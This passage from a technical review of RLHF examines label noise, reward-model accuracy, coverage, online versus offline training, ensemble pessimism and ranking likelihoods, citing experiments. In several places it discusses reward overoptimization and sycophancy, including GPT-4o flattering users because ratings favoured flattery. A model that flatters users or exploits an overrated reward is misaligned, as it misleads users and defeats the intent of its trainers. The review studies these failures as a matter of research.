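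Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal such errors. In Wu's study of 50 people, the form sometimes showed participants the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected.

If labels are wrong at random and a team knows the error rate ε, it can correct the loss cheaply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula for robust DPO:

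corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · (loss as labelled) − ε · (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

With an error rate of ε = 0.2, the correction multiplies the loss on the given label by 1.33 and subtracts a third of the loss on the reversed label. On average, the result equals the loss on correct labels. The correction assumes the same error rate for every pair, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

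*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tested another robust loss, which raised preference accuracy from 55.2% to 58.8% when 40% of labels were reversed. But the loss also raised accuracy from 63.6% to 66.2% on the original data, so most of its advantage didn't depend on the added errors. The paper suggests that the original labels already contained noise.

### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

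Two 2024 papers give reason to doubt that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the quality of the policies trained with them. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the relationship on a larger scale. Across 113 reward models, scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models on one starting policy, which scored 54.1 on their tasks. The table shows six of these runs.

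| Reward model's starting point | Its training data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as policy | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Same as policy | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Same as policy | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Same as policy | Tülu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

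When trained on either mixture containing Tülu data, a reward model that started from Llama Instruct did better on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but using it for PPO produced a worse policy. Malik and colleagues recommend starting the reward model from the same family as the policy. Their experiment does not show why this helps, although they found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own family.

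Among nine reward models that came from the policy's model family and were trained on similar prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models for PPO, but not for ranking the good ones. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show any later decline from overoptimization.

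*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar result for two reward models that write out their reasoning. They did about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even though its reward was still rising. Accuracy does not measure properties such as reward variance, which Razin and colleagues found to affect how fast a policy trains.

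### The seven failures compared

The table ranks the failures by how much they are likely to lower average answer quality when a team trains the policy hard. The ranking is a judgment from the available evidence, and the first two rows are close.

| Failed assumption | Shrinks with more of the same data? | Grows with training? | Visible in held-out accuracy? | Cheap remedy? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
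| Independent annotators | Random errors do, shared ones don't | Yes, if answers can exploit the error | No, if the test labels share it | Only for random errors | Wu's reversed labels; sycophancy in Olmo 3 |
| Known coverage | No | Yes | No, if test pairs come from the old answers | Stopping early; new comparisons cost more | Overoptimization curves; the proof with four answers |
| Realizability | No | Yes, where the model overrates answers | Only if the team knows the noise limit | Sometimes, a larger model | Gopalan and colleagues' example; reward-model size in Ivison and colleagues |
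| Bradley–Terry correctness | No | Yes, if the order is wrong | Rarely, with one label per pair | Repeated labels detect it but may not fix it | The 55–55–95 example; small gains from models of cycles |
| Exact optimization | No | Usually shrinks, which can expose reward errors | No | Often, better tuning or best-of-n | Flat gradients; PPO against DPO |
| Single-round data | Yes, if the standard stays fixed | Only if errors build up between rounds | Partly, on fresh labels | Keep all rounds and restart the policy | Martingale bounds; Wolf and colleagues' four rounds |
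| Fixed features | Usually | Uncertain | Partly, on unfamiliar pairs | Fit the last layer on separate data | Frozen and trained reward models |

The failure of the fixed-features assumption ranks last because training the features usually improves the reward model. The team mainly loses its guarantee. A team that needs a valid bound more than a good policy would rank this failure much higher.

### Labels first or coverage first

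Researchers who consider poor coverage the most serious failure point out that optimization magnifies errors on rare answers. In the earlier three-answer example, exact reweighting raised an overrated answer's probability from 1% to 72%. If the held-out pairs came from the reference policy, only about 2% of them would include that answer, so the error would barely affect accuracy. This view explains why the learned score can rise while quality falls, and why stopping optimization early helps.

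*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) qualifies this argument. It proves that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect the policy under policy-gradient training, because such answers gain probability slowly. Some errors even help, because underrating a common but mediocre answer can keep the policy from settling on it.

The protection weakens as training continues. To keep the policy within ε of the one that the true reward would produce, in total variation distance, the theorem requires the misjudged answers to have an initial probability of at most

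2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest reward error, B the length of the longest feature vector and T the training time. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about one in 2 million at T = 1 and one in 50 billion at T = 2. Coverage therefore matters less in short policy-gradient runs than exact optimization suggests, but the theorem gives little assurance for long ones.

One argument for putting label errors first is that no algorithm can recover a target that the labels measured wrongly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that reward models memorize these errors and that policy training then amplifies them. Label error explains GPT-4o's sycophancy better than poor coverage does. If users like flattery, asking them to rate the new policy's answers produces more labels that favor it.

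The ranking also depends on what the team wants to achieve:

- For average quality, errors on common prompts matter most, and one-factor experiments are a reasonable guide.
- For fairness between groups, disagreement among annotators and the Bradley–Terry assumption come first. If answers improve by 0.2 units for 90% of people and get worse by 1 unit for the other 10%, the average still rises by 0.08. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual preferences, and reports that its scores predict policy quality better than other benchmarks do.
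- For safety on rare prompts, coverage of the prompts comes first. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, 100,000 comparisons contain about ten such prompts, and getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points.

Safety also depends on whose preferences the labels record. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), safety scores stayed high even when half the labels were random, probably because people's preferences on safety are clear. But when Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Instruction-following rose from 44.2 to about 51.

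The failures interact, so they can't be ranked in a single order even for one purpose. With PPO instead of DPO, the 2023 votes lowered safety only to 79.4, so the harm from the same labels depended on the algorithm. Adding mathematics and code prompts lowered the Llama 2 model's average score by 0.4 points but lowered a Llama 3 model's by 6.9, more than any change of algorithm in the study. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that the same comparisons can help one model and harm another.

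A team can rank these failures for its own pipeline by varying both the answers and the annotators in one experiment. It collects four sets of 5,000 comparisons on the same prompts. Two sets contain old answers and two contain the current policy's answers. For each kind of answer, the usual annotators label one set and carefully trained annotators label the other. The team then trains four policies with the same method and stops them at the same KL divergence. People who labelled none of the training data compare each policy with the one trained on old answers and the usual labels. If new answers alone raise the win rate from 50% to 56% and better labels alone raise it to 52%, coverage is the more urgent problem. If neither helps much alone but together they raise it to 65%, the team has to fix both.

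## Which predictions of the theory have held up in experiments

A theorem's prediction can be right even when the theorem's assumptions are false. A fair test of the prediction changes only the factor it concerns and keeps the human comparisons, the starting policy and the amount of optimization the same. Few experiments on language models do all of this.

### Training on the policy's own answers

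Song and colleagues' coverage theorem predicts that online training, which samples answers from the current policy, does better than offline training on a fixed set of comparisons. This is because the data for online training need to cover only policies near the reference policy.

Tang, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) using IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss instead of a logistic one. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public datasets on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from these labels. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size first learned from the same labels, then compared pairs of answers from the current policy. Online training therefore got no extra information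 from the gold model.

In both cases quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At a given KL divergence, online training was generally better, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for offline training but only one configuration for online training, which gave offline training an advantage. However, they did not match compute, and online training uses more because it has to sample answers and train a second model.

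They then tested several rival explanations. To see whether online training does better because its data cover more answers, they saved every labelled pair of answers from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in shuffled order. On three datasets this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, but on the chatbot comparisons it came close to online training. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, so the answers only need to come from a fairly recent version of the policy.

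Training offline on better answers did not close the gap with online training either. When both answers in every pair came from the final online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting policy. Accuracy at recognizing preferred answers did not predict the quality of a policy's own answers. Offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the original pairs and online policies stayed near or below 50%, but the online policies wrote better answers. The gap between offline and online training narrowed only slowly as policy size increased, in tests with up to 11 billion parameters.

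The result depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the better answer of each pair, an offline policy trained on the shuffled pairs matched the online one. A possible reason is that IPO controls the policy's movement only on the answers in each batch. In online training, the current policy produces these answers, but in shuffled data many come from much earlier or later versions of the policy. The proof by Song and colleagues relies on the same weakness in DPO. Supervised training only copies good answers, so the wrong order should harm it less.

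The most useful finding for teams that have to train offline is that offline IPO worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy. A large difference in quality between the two answers did not help if both came from policies far from the starting one.

Tang and colleagues also report a conflict with theory. They take the theory to predict that offline training improves on the policy that generated the data, but their offline policy ended up far worse than the online policy whose answers it was trained on. However, the exact solution for DPO reweights the reference policy, regardless of which policy generated the compared answers, so it does not imply that the trained policy will outperform one that was much better than the reference.

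In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) show when the online advantage disappears. They built tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length. In one, shorter answers were always better, so the best answers were ones the reference policy rarely gave. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, which the reference policy produced often.

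In one experiment, PPO sampled from 64 to 256 answers at a time and used 64 in each update. When it sampled more than 64, the later updates used answers from an outdated policy. Using only fresh answers gave a higher true reward in the first of two tasks but made almost no difference in the second. The benefit also appeared in a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a gold reward model of human preferences.

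Their experiments also show that actively lowering the probability of bad answers can improve results, an effect that could be mistaken for the benefit of fresh data. DPO and PPO lower that probability, whereas supervised training on preferred answers does not. When the best answers were rare under the reference policy, offline DPO beat this supervised training, although neither method sampled new answers. Online DPO, which also uses fresh answers, did best on those tasks. When the best answers were already common, all the methods performed about equally well.

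The 2025 summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues, in which online DPO gained 10 to 12 points, agrees with these results. All three studies used small models. In each, a learned model judged the new answers, so the studies measure the benefit of training on the policy's own answers without the information that fresh human labels would add.

### Marking down uncertain rewards

Zhu and colleagues predict that pessimism prevents the losses caused when a policy pursues overrated answers. A fair test is to train policies on the same comparisons with and without a penalty for uncertainty, then compare them at the same KL divergence. Experimenters can't compute the theorem's confidence set for a neural network, so they usually train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty.

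*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine scores from several reward models: the average and two pessimistic rules, which use either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the combined score was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, which limits the KL divergence to about 8.4 nats, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels contained 25% noise. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. They matched or beat a single reward model at every KL penalty strength.

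Averaging explains part of this success, because it reduces random errors even without a penalty for disagreement. Almost every way of using an ensemble, including the plain average, improved on a single model. The noisy-label result is better evidence for pessimism, since the average failed there while rules that penalized disagreement did not. Wolf and colleagues found less difference between the two approaches. With their larger reward models, both the average and the lowest score improved results greatly.

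Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three linear output layers on one shared network instead. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design reached about the same gold reward as three separate models, while ordinary PPO overoptimized. It resembles the theorem's confidence set, which also varies only the last layer, and has the same weakness. If the shared network fails to represent a difference between answers, that difference can't make the three layers' scores diverge.

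Separate reward models can share errors too. Suppose five models all overrate flattering answers by 2 units, and their scores for any one answer differ with a standard deviation of 0.3. Using the lowest of the five scores instead of their average typically reduces every answer's reward by about 0.35, so flattering answers keep their full undeserved advantage of 2 units over honest ones. Adding more models with the same bias would not help, because their scores differ only through errors they don't share.

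A KL penalty is a much weaker form of pessimism because it does not depend on how much data there is about an answer. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and both have the same estimated reward, but people compared one of them 1,000 times and the other once. A pessimistic method penalizes the second answer far more, while a KL penalty treats both the same.

The KL penalty also grows too slowly to stop a large error. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 2 instead of 0. If all other answers score 0 and β = 0.1, the exact KL-penalized policy multiplies the answer's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and gives it 99.8% of the time.

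A chi-squared penalty is stricter than a KL penalty because it uses the average probability ratio instead of the average logarithm of the ratio. With the same weight of 0.1, the optimal policy would give the overrated answer only 11 times as often as the reference policy, or about once in 90,000 answers. χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, includes such a penalty. The penalty limits the average ratio, which is a standard measure of coverage. But it measures distance from the reference policy, so it reflects uncertainty only if the compared answers came from that policy or a similar one.

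A strong enough KL penalty can make pessimism unnecessary, as Wu and colleagues prove for a fixed dataset. Their method fits a Bradley–Terry reward by maximum likelihood and uses the KL-optimal policy without any markdown. For rewards between 0 and 1, a shortfall of at most ε requires

n ≥ 6 · (1/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover the reference policy's answers, N is the number of candidate rewards and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With C = 1, log(N/δ) = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 12,000 comparisons for β = 1 and 8 trillion for β = 0.1. The theorem therefore gives little reason to rely on a weak KL penalty alone.

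### Sampling without deliberate exploration

Wu and colleagues make a similar prediction for repeated data collection. Many theoretical algorithms explore by adding a bonus to answers whose rewards are uncertain, so that people compare them more often. According to the theorem, a greedy learner that uses its current reward estimate without a bonus also achieves regret that grows like log T over T rounds if there is a KL penalty.

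The proof relies on two effects of the KL penalty. First, the optimal policy for any reward between 0 and 1 gives each answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. Comparisons that include reference answers therefore provide some information about everything the optimal policy might say. Second, the policy changes smoothly with the estimated reward, so its shortfall is at most

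(1/β) · (average squared reward error),

where the average runs over the answers of a policy between the learned and the optimal one. After t comparisons the squared error is of order 1/t, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives a total of order log T.

The value of exploration depends on β. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with reward 1 once in 10,000 times, and all other answers have reward 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good answer less than three times in 10,000, and a learner that never discovers it scores only about 0.00007 lower on the KL-penalized objective. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good answer 69% of the time, and a learner that misses it scores about 0.12 lower. A greedy learner that starts from the reference policy and samples two answers per comparison would need about 5,000 comparisons, on average, to see the good answer once.

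Wu and colleagues simulated only the easy case, with six possible answers, five-dimensional linear models and β = 1, so no answer's probability could change by more than a factor of 2.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they compared greedy sampling with two sizes of exploration bonus. For general preferences, the original exploration method was too hard to implement, so they replaced it with a contest among several sampled answers. Regret grew at a similar rate with and without exploration, but greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret.

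These results are compatible with theory in which exploration helps. Foster and colleagues note that a learner that deliberately seeks informative answers can learn from few labels even if the optimal policy is far from the reference policy. The greedy bound, however, contains the factor e^(1/β), and Wu and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. If it is, exploration should become more valuable as β falls.

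An experiment with a gold reward model could test this on a language model by running greedy and exploring learners with the same number of labels at β = 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The exploring learner could select pairs whose feature differences are least covered by earlier comparisons, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. The gap between the two learners should widen as β falls, provided the reference policy sometimes produces the rare good answers.

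### More comparisons and less error

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues also predicts that the reward model's error in predicted reward gaps should shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. The same rate applies to the shortfall of their pessimistic policy, which has no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the shortfall depends on the squared reward error, so it should shrink as 1/n. If β is 0.1 and the reward error falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the limit on the shortfall falls from 0.1 to 0.025. An experiment that measures the reward model and one that measures a policy with a KL penalty can therefore find different exponents and both agree with the theory.

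To test the exponent, a team needs labels from a gold reward model and at least three dataset sizes, because a fixed error can look like a slower rate. In the earlier example, the error fell from 0.70 with 10,000 comparisons to 0.45 with 40,000. These values fit both an error that shrinks to zero as n^(−0.32) and a square-root law with a fixed error of 0.20. A third run with 160,000 comparisons would distinguish the two, since the error would be about 0.29 under the first and 0.33 under the second.

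In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, the reward error fell as the theory predicts, but their artificial data satisfied every assumption. For language models, an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons allows a rough check. The table gives a prediction for the gain in accuracy from 40,000 to 400,000 comparisons, based on the gain from 8,000 to 40,000 and the assumption that accuracy approaches its limit as 1/√n.

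| Reward model | Gain from 8,000 to 40,000 | Predicted gain from 40,000 to 400,000 | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.7 points | 0.9 points | −0.1 points |
| Trained | 2.7 points | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Regularized | 2.5 points | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

The frozen model, which comes closest to the theorem's assumptions, stopped improving earlier than the square-root law predicts. The fully trained model gained more than twice as much as predicted, possibly because more data also improve its features, which the theorem holds fixed. However, accuracy measures reward error only indirectly. If a small reward error only reverses pairs that are nearly tied, accuracy approaches its limit as 1/n, and the predicted gain for the trained model would be 0.6 points instead of 1.5. More data usually helped, but three sizes without error bars are not enough to establish an exponent.

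Two earlier results differ from the square-root pattern. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, whereas a square-root law has no such threshold. Aouad and colleagues measured a peak gold score that grew more slowly than √n, but that score reflects how much optimization the data can support, not the average reward error on the compared pairs.

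The rate also depends on the kind of preference, because errors that annotators share, such as favoring confident but false answers, do not shrink as n grows. A single scaling curve for a mixed dataset can hide this difference, so it is better to plot a separate curve for each kind of preference.

### Whole rankings or separate pairs

InstructGPT's labelers ranked several answers at once, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues predict that a reward model learns more from the same rankings if it uses the probability of the whole order. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, people choose the best answer first, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three answers with rewards a, b and c, the probability of ranking them in that order is

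[e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)] · [e^b / (e^b + e^c)].

Both methods converge to the true reward if the model is correct. With many rankings, the full likelihood has lower variance because it accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same ranking. The full likelihood also had lower error in simulations with three features, up to 500 rankings, and four or nine answers per ranking, and its advantage was larger with nine.

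The gain from using rankings whole may be too small to matter in practice. If all answers to a prompt have the same true reward, the asymptotic variances imply that splitting rankings into pairs requires about 6% more rankings for the same precision with four answers and 14% more with nine. On that basis, InstructGPT's 33,000 split rankings gave about the same precision as 29,000 to 31,000 rankings used whole. These figures change when the rewards differ.

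The published upper bounds rank the two methods in the opposite order. The bound for the full likelihood contains an extra factor of K², where K is the number of answers per ranking, so the method appears 16 times worse with four answers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. A team that chose its training method by comparing the two bounds would pick the worse one even when all the assumptions hold.

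Splitting rankings into pairs can work better than using the full likelihood when the Plackett–Luce model is wrong. In the earlier example with three near-copies of an informative answer and one short answer, 70% of people prefer the informative one. Suppose they rank all three copies above the short answer, and the other 30% rank all three below it. The pairs then give the correct reward gap of 0.85. The full likelihood gives a gap of about 1.37, which predicts that people would choose the informative answer 80% of the time. This gap is too large because the full likelihood counts each copy placed above the short answer as a separate choice, although each person made only one.

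The simulation therefore doesn't show which method works better for language models. The pipelines described earlier mostly train on pairs, so their results don't test the prediction either. A team with rankings could train the same reward model with both methods and compare each version's predicted win rates with new pairwise labels, analyzing prompts that contain near-copies separately.

### How predictions outlive their assumptions

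Some predictions hold under weaker assumptions than the theorem's. With independent labels and fixed features, maximum likelihood usually approaches the best available reward at the square-root rate even if that reward is not the true one, so an experiment can confirm the rate even when realizability fails. Online training can also succeed with an inaccurate reward model, as long as the model still ranks the current policy's answers better than chance. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the preference model's accuracy fell as the policy changed but stayed well above the policies' own accuracy.

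Online training can outperform offline training without exact optimization. An exactly optimal policy gives better answers a larger increase in probability, so the size of the increase should rank its own answers by quality. For the policies that Tang and colleagues trained, this ranking was never significantly better than chance, yet online training still outperformed offline training.

In other cases the prediction holds, but for a different reason than the theory gives. An ensemble can reduce overoptimization by averaging out random errors, without any pessimism. A team applying the result elsewhere needs to know the cause, because a few more reward models may help if averaging is responsible, but the team should adjust the size of the penalty if it is pessimism. Optimizing against the same ensemble's average score and its lowest score, then comparing the results at the same KL divergence,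 would help separate the two.

The verdicts below apply to language models, so a simulation that satisfies the theorem's assumptions does not count as a test.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence | Rival explanation or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online training beats a fixed dataset | Supported, when the reference policy rarely gives the best answers | Tang and colleagues; Tajwar and colleagues | Lowering the probability of bad answers also helps |
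| Wider coverage alone closes that gap | Contradicted for IPO on three of four datasets | Offline training on shuffled online data | Coverage was enough with a supervised loss |
| Pessimism reduces overoptimization | Supported in direction only | Reward-model ensembles | Averaging explains part of the gain, and shared errors remain |
| Greedy sampling suffices with a KL penalty | Untested | Simulation with six answers and β = 1 | Exploration may matter when β is small |
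| Reward error shrinks as 1/√n | Supported in direction only | Accuracy of reward models trained on more comparisons | Learned features and fixed errors change the curve |
| The full ranking likelihood beats splitting into pairs | Untested | Simulation with four and nine answers | Near-copies can reverse the advantage |
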